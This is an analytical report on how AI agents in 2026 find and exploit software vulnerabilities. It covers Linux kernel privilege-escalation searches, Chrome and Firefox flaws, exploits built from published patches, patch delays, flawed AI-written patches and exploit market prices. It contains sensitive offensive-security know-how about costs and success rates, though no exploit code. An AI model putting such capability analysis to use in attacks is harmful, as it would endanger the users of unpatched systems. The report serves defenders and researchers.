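The low estimate can still be useful to a defender. Flaws that neither side can find do no harm for now, so the current risk depends on how many of the flaws attackers can find remain unfixed. That risk rises when a new model makes hard flaws easy to find. In the example, maintainers who fix every flaw that either search found will have removed 84 of the 100 easy flaws but only about 75 of the 1,900 hard ones.

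#### What people found twice

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, contains the best-known measurement of how often different people find the same flaws. They obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, many of which their owners had kept secret for years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection.

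Rescorla's fitted curves imply much more overlap. Ozment and Schechter report that he estimated half-lives of 10 months to 3.5 years, the time in which people would find half of a program's remaining flaws. Any one flaw would therefore have an 18% to 56% chance of being found each year. But Rescorla deliberately assumed that people would eventually find every flaw, which raises his estimates. Ablon and Bogart's figure is probably too low, because nobody can count the flaws that someone else has also found and kept secret.

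A low rate of rediscovery can mean that there are many flaws or that few people are looking, so we can't assume the 5.7% rate will hold when anyone can start a search for a few thousand dollars. A small example from 2026 suggests far more overlap. OpenAI says its Codex Security tool independently identified code patterns matching four of six vulnerabilities later fixed in dnsmasq, a program that many home routers use. Six flaws in one program are too few to give a general rate, but the overlap is what we would expect if Simon was right that searchers think alike.

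Duplicate reports are a poor substitute for such comparisons. Wu, at Northwestern University, notes that the automatic testing tool syzkaller uncovered 3,736 Linux kernel bugs in three years and that nearly half of the reports were duplicates. These duplicates came from a single tool, which can report one bug many times when it causes different crashes. They show how much sorting maintainers have to do, but reveal very little about how often independent searchers find the same bug.

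Counting the duplicate reports that maintainers receive can also understate how often the same vulnerability is found more than once. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme to fix open-source software in which engineers at the security company Trail of Bits remove duplicates before sending anything to maintainers, which saves the maintainers work.

### Two searches of the Linux kernel

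OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, reports that agents found 948 distinct privilege-escalation flaws in the Linux kernel, wrote working exploits for them and drafted patches. The API cost was $1.2 million. None of the exploits is a remote attack through the network stack.

The agents tested the flaws on virtual machines running a standard Linux distribution with its protections on, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). They started with 2,308 suspected flaws, reproduced 1,724, and wrote 1,169 working exploits. OpenAI compared the variants and the fixes they needed, and concluded that the exploits covered 948 distinct flaws. The average cost was about $1,280 per exploitable flaw, including unsuccessful searches.

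OpenAI examined a sample of the exploits from the search and identified at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. This is much stronger evidence that agents can go beyond known techniques than the single exploit in ExploitBench whose method two specialists had already considered. OpenAI has not published the techniques, so other experts can't yet say whether they had seen them before.

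The October run is the nearest thing to a repeat scan of a major system:

| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unreleased cybersecurity model |
| Distinct exploitable flaws | 166 | 948 |
| Cost | $513,690 | $1.21 million |
| Cost per flaw | About $3,100 | About $1,280 |

The kernel became less secure by the measure Ozment and Schechter proposed, because each flaw cost less than half as much to find and exploit. The kernel had probably improved, but the better model lowered the cost per flaw faster than three months of fixes could raise it. OpenAI also spent more than twice as much in October, which explains part of the larger total but not the lower cost per flaw.

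A fair test of depletion would run the July model again on the October kernel. If it found far fewer than 166 flaws for the same money, the fixes would have removed many of the flaws it could find. The overlap between the original July run and the October run would also help estimate the total number of flaws. As an invented example, if none of the July flaws had been fixed and the October run found 150 of them again, the formula would put the total at about 1,050, and the newer model would have found nearly all of them. If it found only 40 again, the total would be about 3,900.

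Other people may have been finding the same flaws. Radar Digital reports that at the end of the ten-day run and analysis, 61 of the 948 flaws already had fixes in the kernel, another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were publicly discussing 299. If those groups don't overlap, they make up 43% of the total. That share isn't a rediscovery rate, because the counts only partly reflect independent work by Linux developers. OpenAI had also submitted hundreds of reports, which could have started many of the discussions.

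The Linux kernel's statistics also show no drop in supply. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* reports that the count per release was approaching a record 2,000. Linux's developers give a vulnerability identifier to almost any bug that might affect security, so most of the 2,000 are probably much less serious than OpenAI's 948. A rising count mainly shows that people are searching harder, just as OpenBSD's falling count may have shown that some people had lost interest in searching.

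OpenAI may have found similarly abundant flaws in another kernel. The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that OpenAI said a model had flagged over 400 privilege-escalation flaws in a popular operating-system kernel, which the company did not name. If that kernel was also Linux, the figure would be an interim count between the July and October totals.

### Chrome and Firefox

Browsers are more likely than the Linux kernel to run short of vulnerabilities, because their makers have the money and staff to search repeatedly and an attacker needs a way through each of several layers. Of the 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic reported, the 13 sandbox escapes matter most here, because relatively little code can contain one. Fixing 13 would make a full chain much harder to build if there were only 20 in total, but would hardly affect an attacker if there were 500.

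The public record isn't enough to distinguish between those possibilities. Google credits whoever reported a flaw, not any others who had found it. In the one known collision, XBOW replaced a flaw that Google already knew about with another, which suggests that other flaws were available at that layer, at least to a skilled team.

Google is well placed to estimate how many sandbox escapes remain, because XBOW, Anthropic and Google's own agent all looked for them in the same year. Google receives the reports and could count how many of Anthropic's 13 escapes its own agents had found independently.

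The figures for Firefox cover the start of a search. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. The model reported its first memory error after 20 minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted that error, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

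That pace indicates that the first search was far from exhausting the supply of flaws, but a first search with any new tool is likely to find many. To measure depletion, someone would have to search a later version of Firefox with the same model and budget, and count flaws in old code separately from flaws in new code.

Ben Asher and colleagues used another test that could be adapted for this purpose. They gave Opus 4.6 older versions of Firefox to see whether it could find flaws that people discovered later, and it found a high percentage of them. If a model finds, say, 80% of the later-discovered flaws in an old version, then fixing everything it finds in the current version should remove a large part of what people would discover next. As with the exploit benchmarks, the model may remember some of the old flaws from training, so the test would be more reliable on recent ones.

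### What very old flaws can tell us

On 16 October 2026, Calif published an exploit that gains root access through a 37-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's kernel. A flaw of that age dates from about 1989, seven years before OpenBSD split from NetBSD, so it was almost certainly part of the 1998 code that Ozment and Schechter studied. It survived the developers' audit before that version, the seven and a half years of the study, and the two decades since.

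Other software also has old flaws like OpenBSD's. Anthropic says many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and in May Calif exploited a 21-year-old flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many websites.

The old flaws show that years of human attention are a poor guide to what an agent will find. Their age alone doesn't show that old software is full of undiscovered flaws, because a program with only three flaws left, all of them hard to find, would also produce very old ones. The estimate that people had found two-thirds of OpenBSD's older flaws can only have covered the kinds of flaws people were then finding. Like the hard flaws in the overlap example, those that almost nobody could have found left no trace in the data.

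Further searches of a system are better evidence of how many flaws remain than the age of any single flaw. FreeBSD fixed the NFS flaw in March. In late May, Calif published an AI audit of FreeBSD, which had found 15 more kernel bugs. Three allowed remote code execution, five allowed privilege escalation, and one let a program escape from a virtual machine. FreeBSD was clearly not close to running out of serious flaws, and fixing the NFS flaw made little difference to an attacker who could search for others.

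### How fast new code adds flaws

Even a search that found every existing flaw would have to be repeated, because developers keep changing their software. Ozment and Schechter found an average of 6.6 reported vulnerabilities per million lines of OpenBSD code, with individual versions ranging from 0 to 33. Larger changes did not reliably bring more vulnerabilities. One version with about 420,000 new or altered lines accounted for 14, while another with 2.2 million accounted for 4. The smaller change had added security software, including OpenSSL, and people may have searched that software more closely for flaws.

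These densities are minimums because they include only flaws found by 2005. OpenAI's single search for one kind of flaw found 948 in roughly 40 million lines of Linux code, or about 24 per million. The two systems differ too much for a close comparison, and Ozment and Schechter counted each group of related flaws as one. But a difference this large suggests that the old figures greatly understate how many exploitable flaws new code introduces.

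Programmers' growing experience has not solved the problem either. Shi and colleagues found that OpenBSD and Firefox became more secure as they aged because people removed old flaws, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

If new code adds *a* flaws a year and defenders remove a fraction *r* of those present each year, the supply settles at

*N* = *a* / *r*

If developers add 200 flaws a year (an invented figure) and defenders remove 20% of existing flaws annually, the total settles at about 1,000. If cheap searches let defenders remove 80%, it settles at about 250. Cheap discovery can therefore shrink the supply a great deal if defenders also fix what they find, but the supply reaches zero only if developers stop adding flaws.

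Maintainers have an advantage with new code because they can search a change before releasing it, which leaves attackers only the vulnerabilities that the maintainers' model missed. This advantage is smaller in open projects such as Linux, where developers discuss most changes in public. It also lasts only as long as the maintainers' model is as good as the attackers', so each new generation of models is a reason to search the whole program again.

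## Can patches reach users before exploits do?

Patches don't reliably reach users before exploits do. In tests during 2026, agents turned published fixes into exploits within hours, whereas a fix takes days to reach most Windows computers and can take months to reach a hospital device or a home router. An attacker who starts from a fix doesn't need a zero-day, because the fixed flaw, called an N-day, can still be exploited on any machine the fix hasn't reached. The time between a fix becoming visible and reaching users is called the patch gap. According to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, N-days cause a large share of the harm that exploits do in practice.

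### Why a fix points to the flaw

A security fix usually changes a small part of a program, close to the mistake it repairs. An attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the change, then work out what could go wrong without it. Brumley and colleagues automated a simple form of this in 2008. If the source code is secret, attackers compare the compiled programs, which takes longer because compiled code lacks the names and types that make source code easier to follow.

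Developers often publish a test along with a fix, so that nobody reintroduces the mistake. The test may trigger the flaw in the old version, which gives attackers a starting point for an exploit. Mozilla keeps reports of serious Firefox bugs private for a while, but anyone can read the fixed source code before the release that includes it.

This comparison used to take specialists weeks. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in Citrix's network equipment, took about two weeks. The security company Mandiant studied 25 N-days in 2020 and found that attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them. Software makers could therefore release updates monthly and roll them out in stages, and most users still got the fix in time.

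### Where a fix waits

Microsoft publishes a repaired file on the same day as the update that contains it, so the patch gap for Windows starts at release. In open-source software, the gap starts earlier, when developers add the fix to the public code. Linux fixes have the longest route to users. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fix enters the main kernel first. Developers then port it to several older versions they still maintain, and each distribution, such as Ubuntu, ports it again to its own kernel.

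| Software | When attackers can see the fix | When users get it |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | When it enters the public source code | At the next release (a median of 19 days later in Anthropic's sample), after a restart |
| Chrome | When it enters the public source code | Within days if Google fast-tracks it, otherwise weeks, after a restart |
| Windows, with Microsoft's Autopatch service | On release day | 90% of devices receive it within 7 days, with a forced restart on day 11 |
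| Linux distributions | When it enters the main kernel | Often dozens of days later, sometimes more than half a year |
| Desktop apps with their own copy of Chrome | When it enters Chrome's source code | Weeks or months later |

### Exploits from Firefox and Windows patches

Xiao and colleagues tested how much of this time an attacker with an agent would need. They used 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla released in February and March 2026. The model received each source change without its test, along with the severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no access to the internet or to Mozilla's private report. A crash counted only if the same input didn't crash the fixed engine, which ruled out unrelated bugs. An exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript cannot normally access.

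The researchers also chose 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The model worked without source code, using what an attacker would have on release day, mainly the old and new compiled files and Microsoft's short public advisory. Success meant turning an ordinary account into SYSTEM, the account with full control of a Windows machine.

| Task | Patches | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
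|---|---|---|---|
| Crash Firefox's JavaScript engine | 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Run its own code in that engine | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Crash the Windows kernel | 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Gain full control of Windows | 21 | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes and its first working exploit in just under an hour. All eight exploits were ready within about 12 hours. These times come from the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, with the clock restarted for each flaw. They therefore apply to an attacker who runs agents on all the fixes at once.

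The fastest exploit was based on a fix that Mozilla had made public 18 days before it released Firefox 148. The experiment took place later, but an attacker who had this model at the time could have had a working exploit for nearly all of those 18 days.

The Firefox test was easier than a real attack in two ways. A real attacker would have to pick out the security fixes from Mozilla's ordinary code changes, but the model received only security fixes. The model also attacked the JavaScript engine separately from the rest of the browser, so it never had to escape the sandbox around the process that handles a web page. On the other hand, Firefox leaves attackers less time than most software does, because it updates itself and Mozilla now issues small releases roughly weekly instead of monthly.

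On Windows, the 18 crashes took up to six hours and cost about $2,200, or roughly $120 each. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. Crashing a program is still far cheaper than controlling it, even when the patch shows where the flaw is. Opus 4.8 several times gained the ability to read and write kernel memory and found an address that defeated KASLR, but it never combined these into an exploit.

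In the study by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview exploited 8 of the 21 Windows flaws and 8 of the 18 Firefox flaws. These results are narrower than their conclusion that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, but an attacker often needs only one working exploit. All the Windows exploits require an account on the machine, so an attacker would use them late in a browser chain or to extend an existing break-in.

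The results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which updates to install first. Microsoft had rated exploitation as unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview crashed the kernel through 13 of those 14 and gained full control through at least one rated "unlikely", the lowest category. Most of these results are only crashes, so they don't prove the ratings wrong in general, but they suggest that ratings based on what human attackers find worthwhile will underestimate the risk from agents.

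### Known flaws in the Linux kernel

In Anthropic's April test on 100 known Linux flaws, Mythos Preview picked 40 as promising and exploited more than half of those, or at least 21.

Pu and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, studied an earlier step, getting from a patch to a crash. They took 100 Linux flaws from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for demonstrating exploits, so the flaws were already known to be exploitable. Their agent received only the patch. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it crashed the unpatched kernel in 56 cases, taking 12 minutes and costing $2.49 on average. Failed attempts took longer and cost more, so the average across all 100 cases was 19 minutes and $4.02. Including failed attempts, each reproduced flaw cost about $7. Repeated runs raised the success rate to 64%.

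The success rate stayed above half for flaws reported after the model's training data ended, so memorization doesn't explain the result. Pu and colleagues didn't ask the agent for exploits, and most of the work of building one remains after triggering a crash. Still, for a few hundred dollars, an agent using a 2025 model went through a hundred patches and showed which of the patched flaws it could trigger.

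### Hacktron's attacks on Chrome

Many desktop programs include their own copy of Chrome's engine, and updating Chrome doesn't update that copy. In April 2026, the copy in the chat program Discord was at version 138, nine major versions behind. Hacktron asked Claude Opus to attack it with flaws that Google had already fixed in newer versions.

The model tried 27 approaches that failed. It couldn't exploit one flaw that Hacktron's researcher knew how to use, and neither of them could work out how to exploit another that real attackers had used. The researcher finally assigned the model a V8 flaw and a publicly disclosed way out of the V8 sandbox. After a week, $2,283 in fees and about 20 hours of the researcher's time, the resulting chain opened Calculator. The researcher didn't explain any exploitation techniques, and mainly stopped sessions that weren't making progress and suggested better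 targets.

This chain did not have to escape a renderer sandbox, because Discord ran its main window without one and Hacktron demonstrated the attack on a test copy of Chrome 138 with the sandbox switched off. The chain therefore needed only two flaws, while an attack on ordinary Chrome usually needs three. An attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to get the malicious script into the program. Other apps on the researcher's computer had outdated copies of Chrome with the sandbox on. The researcher believed Opus could have helped attack those too, but had run out of patience with guiding it.

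The exploit also worked when the researcher tried it on an everyday copy of Chrome. Google had released the fix, but the researcher hadn't yet clicked the update button.

Hacktron repeated the exercise in July with newer models and a much newer target. ThreatCluster's *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Constructs Chrome Exploit Chain* (2026) reports that Hacktron had three models study V8's public security fixes, and that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra built a working exploit for Chrome 149. The exploit used flaws in V8 and its WebAssembly code and opened Calculator on a Mac. ThreatCluster calls it a renderer exploit and mentions no flaw in the browser process or the operating system, so the result is evidence that the model could take over a renderer but doesn't establish that it escaped the renderer sandbox.

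### How Chrome is shortening the gap

Google used to take 35 days to get a Chrome fix to users. It cut the delay to 15 days by releasing security updates every two weeks, then switched to weekly updates with Chrome 116, according to BetaNews' *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security*. Google expected the weekly schedule to deliver fixes 3.5 days sooner on average.

That figure follows from the interval between updates. If fixes are ready at random times and an update goes out every *T* days, a fix waits *T*/2 days on average. This is 7 days with fortnightly updates and 3.5 with weekly ones. In July 2026 Google was piloting two security updates a week, which would cut the average to 1.75 days. Starting with Chrome 153, major versions now arrive every two weeks. Google's *Fresher features, faster fixes* gives a smaller patch gap as one reason for this schedule.

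If an exploit is ready in an hour, no realistic update schedule can get the patch to users first, but frequent updates shorten the time the exploit is useful. An attacker who pays $2,000 for an exploit gets less for the money if it works for two days instead of a month.

#### Sorting and fixing reports

Google can release fixes quickly only if it also handles bug reports quickly. By March 2026, Chrome's security team had already received more reports that year than in all of 2025. A person used to spend 5 to 30 minutes or more on each one. An automated system now removes spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the bug on the affected versions, estimates its severity and sends it to the right developer. Google estimates this saves hundreds of hours a month.

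Models also draft fixes for most of the vulnerabilities. One agent proposes several fixes, another criticises them, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined.

Each of those fixes removes a risk for people with a current browser, but it also gives attackers a public clue to a flaw that remains in older copies. Discord's Chrome was nine versions behind when Hacktron attacked it. A copy that far behind after a thousand fixes would give an attacker many more flaws to choose from.

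A flaw that Google catches before release never becomes an N-day. Its tools check every proposed code change, and in May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

#### Waiting for a restart

Chrome downloads updates in the background but applies them only when it restarts. Google says it can triage and fix an urgent bug, then test and release the patch, in one or two days, so the wait for a restart may be a large part of the remaining delay before users are protected. People put off restarting because they have work open. Google is developing a way to replace Chrome's processes one at a time while the browser keeps running. On Macs, Chrome 150 and later restart automatically if an update is waiting and the user has closed every window.

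Chrome also includes about 1,700 third-party components, and a flaw in one may become public before Google updates its copy. In 2026 Google began moving all of these components to automatic updates.

### Reports waiting for review and repair

Most open-source projects have far fewer staff than Chrome. To spare them false alarms, Anthropic has people check its models' findings before reporting them, but the backlog of unchecked findings has kept growing. Between 8 October and 2 November, the number of candidate flaws Anthropic listed rose from just over 29,000 to 37,966, while the number reviewed by outside firms rose from about 6,000 to 6,376.

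The reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they examined, so most of the unreviewed ones are probably real flaws too. But Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if it is a duplicate or lies in code that attackers can hardly reach, so some of the unreviewed findings may be of those kinds.

Repairs lag further behind. The 22 May figures come from a mailing-list post quoting Anthropic's public dashboard, and the later figures come from the dashboard itself.

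| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The true number of patches may be higher, because Anthropic may not hear of every fix. Maintainers also decide not to repair some flaws.

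In October Anthropic began sending reports that no person has reviewed to projects that want them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as a fast track for maintainers who already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers check the reports themselves, so they no longer have to wait for Anthropic to do it. That suits a well-staffed project, but in a project run by two volunteers, the reports would wait for the volunteers instead.

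The flaws in this backlog are still private, so the patch gap has not yet begun for them. If maintainers cleared the backlog in a month, they would fix thousands of flaws that attackers might otherwise find. But they would also publish thousands of fixes at once, leaving every system that updates slowly with thousands of new N-days.

### Can models write the patches too?

Models could patch the flaws they find, which would reduce the maintainers' work. But a published patch that only partly fixes a flaw can be worse than none, because it shows attackers where to look while users believe they are safe.

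1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a large test of such patches. The password-manager company chose six recent flaws in software that included Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet write in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that they deliberately picked flaws whose real fixes had required changes in several places. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per flaw, or 6,480 in all. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look up the real fix.

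| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

*Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026) reports that 4.5% of the models' patches introduced new vulnerabilities. When a patch failed, it was usually because the model had closed the route used by one known attack and left others open. Among the patches that counted as fixes, more than a third blocked the way to the dangerous code without making that code safe.

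#### How far to trust the failure rate

The 53.9% comes from six flaws that were all hard to repair, and results varied widely between them, so it is not a failure rate for AI patches in general. In some tests, the researchers gave the models wrong information to imitate a developer who has misunderstood the bug. The share of clean fixes was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. The wrong guidance therefore lowered the overall result, but it explains only a little of the gap between 26% and the 67% or more that 1Password had expected.

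In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler reports further criticism from the security company Trail of Bits that some prompts forbade the models to test their work and that both models ran at default effort settings. Trail of Bits found that 86% of the patches it examined blocked the attack 1Password had supplied. This is an upper limit on the share of real fixes, because a patch can block one attack but leave the flaw open to another.

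The grading is also uncertain, since the two models judged the patches. The blog flyingpenguin cites the paper's admission that the graders missed most of the defects they were supposed to catch. This is a serious weakness, but if the graders overlooked defects, the true share of clean patches would be even lower than 26%. The blog's stronger complaint is that the test had no human baseline, so nobody knows how many of these six flaws a hurried programmer would have repaired correctly on the first attempt.

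1Password has since acknowledged that its test conditions may have held the models back, and says stronger checking is the next thing to test. Checking only that the original crash no longer happens won't be enough. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on research showing that AI patches can stop a crash without fixing the bug, and that benchmarks often miss the difference.

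An attempted patch cost $2 to $3, so generating patches is no longer the expensive part. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging whether a complex patch is right often takes as much understanding as writing one. If so, automatic patches save skilled maintainers little time on the hardest flaws. They should help more with simple flaws, where a missing check has an obvious place to go. In both cases an attacker's agent has an easier task, because it can run an exploit to see whether it works, while no single test can show that a patch blocks every way to exploit the flaw.

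### Updates that pass through other hands

Google sends Chrome fixes straight to users' computers, but the fix for the Linux flaw behind the multipath TCP exploit had to pass through each distribution. Some distributions still lacked the kernel developers' fix when Anthropic presented its attack in October. Distributors also rated the flaw's severity differently, so a company that installs the highest-rated fixes first might patch one server immediately and leave another with the same flaw until routine maintenance.

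Anthropic withheld the exploit's code, but withholding it gives less protection than it once did because the fix is public. Nobody has publicly shown an agent rebuilding that exploit from the patch. In the closest case, Claude built Calif's exploit for FreeBSD's file-sharing flaw from the public advisory.

Firmware, the software built into a device, adds more steps. Many home routers use dnsmasq, in which Anthropic's models found several flaws. After dnsmasq's developers fix a flaw, the router's maker has to build and test new firmware, and then the owner has to install it. This can take months, and the maker may never update a router it no longer supports. Xiao and colleagues expect industrial control systems and medical devices to become more exposed for similar reasons. Operators of this equipment may allow changes only during fixed maintenance periods, or may have promised that it will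 never stop running.

A short formula shows how delay and cheap discovery combine. If developers publish *f* fixes a year for some product, and each takes an average of *d* days to reach a device, the number of publicly known flaws open on that device at any time is about

*f* × *d* / 365

With invented numbers for the fixes and delays, this gives:

| Fixes published per year | Browser that updates in 7 days | Device that updates in 180 days |
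|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 2 | About 49 |
| 500 | About 10 | About 247 |

If agents find five times as many flaws and developers fix them all, the browser's maker can get back to two open flaws by cutting the delay from seven days to about a day and a half. Google's plans for Chrome are roughly on that scale. The device's owner would have to cut the delay from 180 days to 36, which means sending a technician about five times as often.

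This supports Ptacek's view that equipment someone has to visit to patch is a bigger worry than Chrome. Such a device may still be harder to attack, for instance because an attacker can't reach it from the internet or get a copy to practise on. An operator who can't install a fix until the next maintenance period can make the device harder to reach in the meantime by closing the affected port or taking the device off the network.

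## Who can build these exploits now, and have attackers done so?

One specialist using a public AI model can now build a full Chrome exploit chain for less than a sixth of what Google pays for one. Only AI companies and the organisations they have vetted can use the strongest models without the usual blocks, but models that anyone can download are about half a year behind. No attack that researchers have tied to AI is known to have used an AI-built browser chain or TCP/IP stack exploit.

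### What a browser chain is worth

XBOW's chain cost about $40,000 in model fees and earned $250,000 from Google, which buys exploits to fix the flaws. A broker might have offered much more. Brokers keep the flaws secret and resell the exploits to clients who want to use them. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares published prices as of early 2026. TrendAI, a security company, runs the Pwn2Own hacking contests and buys flaws itself to report them.

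| Exploit | Buyer | Published price |
|---|---|---|
| Full Chrome chain | Google | Up to $250,000 |
| Full browser chain | Pwn2Own contest, 2024 | $85,000–$200,000 |
| Chrome chain, mobile | Crowdfense, a broker | $2–3 million |
| Chrome chain, desktop | Crowdfense | $1.5 million |
| Firefox chain | Crowdfense | $300,000 |
| Privilege escalation on Linux | Crowdfense | $100,000 |
| Control of a business firewall or router | Crowdfense | $75,000–$100,000 |
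| Control of a home router | Crowdfense | $50,000 |
| Printer exploit | Pwn2Own contest, 2024 | $3,000–$10,000 |

Brokers' price lists show what a broker might pay, not what sellers get. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) contrasts a broker's advertised maximum of $20 million with actual sales at about $162,000 per exploit. Former brokers have described taking a commission of 15 to 17%. One paid sellers nothing in advance and spread most of the money over three to six months.

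The list prices also depend on scarcity. OpenAI's cost was about $1,280 per exploitable Linux flaw, far below Crowdfense's $100,000 price, but no broker would pay that price 948 times. The prices also depend on secrecy, which is harder to promise when other people can run the same search. In *To the Frontier and Back Again*, McIntosh (2026) describes finding two Windows zero-days with Claude Opus 4.8, then learning that other people had found both.

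#### Google's changing rewards

In April 2026, Google cut its rewards for single flaws but kept the top reward for a full chain. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, the base reward for a memory error in Chrome fell to $500, with more for flaws that attackers can easily reach and exploit. A full chain could earn 500 times that base reward. Some rewards fell by 90%, and Google phased out bonuses for demonstrating code execution or arbitrary memory access after a surge in AI-assisted submissions.

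Google said AI had made it much easier to find variants of known flaws and propose fixes. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* also quotes the company as saying it was changing its products to make full chains harder to build.

Six months later Google raised the base reward to $2,000, apparently because it had cut too far for the flaws it most wanted reported. SecurityWeek's *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (2026) describes the change as a shift towards complex memory errors. According to Gangwar's *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (2026), controlled reads and crashes in Chrome's browser, graphics and network processes now earn $4,000, and high-impact flaws earn up to $20,000.

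The rewards suggest that Google considered ordinary flaws common and working exploit chains still rare. But Google may have made part of the April cut because of the time it spent reading bad reports. In October it temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source reward programme. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, reports that automated submissions had risen sharply and that Google considered many of them invalid.

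### What the failed runs cost

The cost of one successful run leaves out every run that found nothing. If a run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, the average cost of a success is

*c* / *s*

The OpenBSD search by Carlini and colleagues was roughly equivalent to a thousand runs at $20 each, where each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

An attacker who needs a result has to budget more than the average cost. With those odds, a thousand runs still leave a 37% chance of finding nothing, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A 95% chance of success takes about 3,000 runs, or $60,000. Each stage of a browser chain requires its own search, which adds to the total cost.

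Published costs are also biased because teams rarely publicise a campaign that failed. A campaign with XBOW's $40,000 bill breaks even on fees if its chance of success is at least the fees divided by the payment:

| Payment for the chain | Chance of success needed to cover $40,000 |
|---|---|
| $1.5 million, Crowdfense's list price | About 3% |
| $250,000, Google's top reward | 16% |
| $162,000, the sale price in Ellis's example | 25% |

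The fees don't include people's time, which can be most of a small project's cost. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* puts the total for Hacktron's attack at about $6,283. Calif earned $117,000 from Google for a Chrome exploit chain, but Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* says the chain took three months of part-time work, even though AI tools did most of it.

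A buyer who wants to keep using an exploit also has to maintain it, because each update can move data in memory, add a mitigation or fix a flaw the exploit needs. Ellis estimates that within 12 to 18 months, maintaining an exploit for a well-defended target costs more than finding the flaws and building the exploit did. Agents should make maintenance cheaper, since they can test an exploit against each new version automatically. But once the vendor has fixed a flaw the exploit needs, they would have to find a replacement.

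### Will attackers turn to ordinary targets?

Ptacek compares the rewards of different targets to explain why he expects attackers to turn to printers, routers and hospital systems. A criminal who breaks into a hospital can demand a ransom, but *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that a reliable Chrome exploit has been worth more, and that companies with vulnerable equipment have relied on that difference.

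Cheaper exploits could change that. Suppose an attacker can reach 40 owners of an obscure device and expects to make $1,000 from each. The attacker would lose $60,000 if the exploit cost $100,000 to build, but would make $38,000 if it cost $2,000. The same fall in cost makes little difference to whether Chrome is worth attacking, because Chrome has billions of users.

#### Attackers were already moving

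Attackers often targeted firewalls, routers and remote-access devices even before agents could build such exploits. Google found that 48% of the zero-days attackers used in 2025 were in business technology, according to SANS, a security training organisation. That share was a record, largely because of attacks on security and networking devices.

TrendAI thinks price is one reason. Crowdfense offers 15 times as much for a desktop Chrome chain as for control of a Cisco or Fortinet device, yet one such device can let an attacker into a whole company. State-sponsored groups can afford to use a $100,000 exploit widely and lose it when someone notices. In mid-March 2025, one group began exploiting a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access system that Ivanti had fixed about a month earlier. Around 33,000 of these systems are in use, mainly in companies and governments.

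This fits Ptacek's view that attackers weigh effort against reward, but it weakens his claim that skilled attackers have ignored dull equipment, because they were already attacking firewalls. His argument applies better to products that few people have examined, such as printers and specialised hospital systems, but the public figures don't show a wave of attacks on those.

#### Evidence from 2026

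The security company VulnCheck tracks which flaws attackers use. In September, it found that attackers had exploited two of 300 flaws discovered by Anthropic or its Project Glasswing partners, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. One was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and the other was in Rejetto, a small file server. Ptacek writes that Carlini's scripts found a flaw of the same type in Ghost, possibly the same one.

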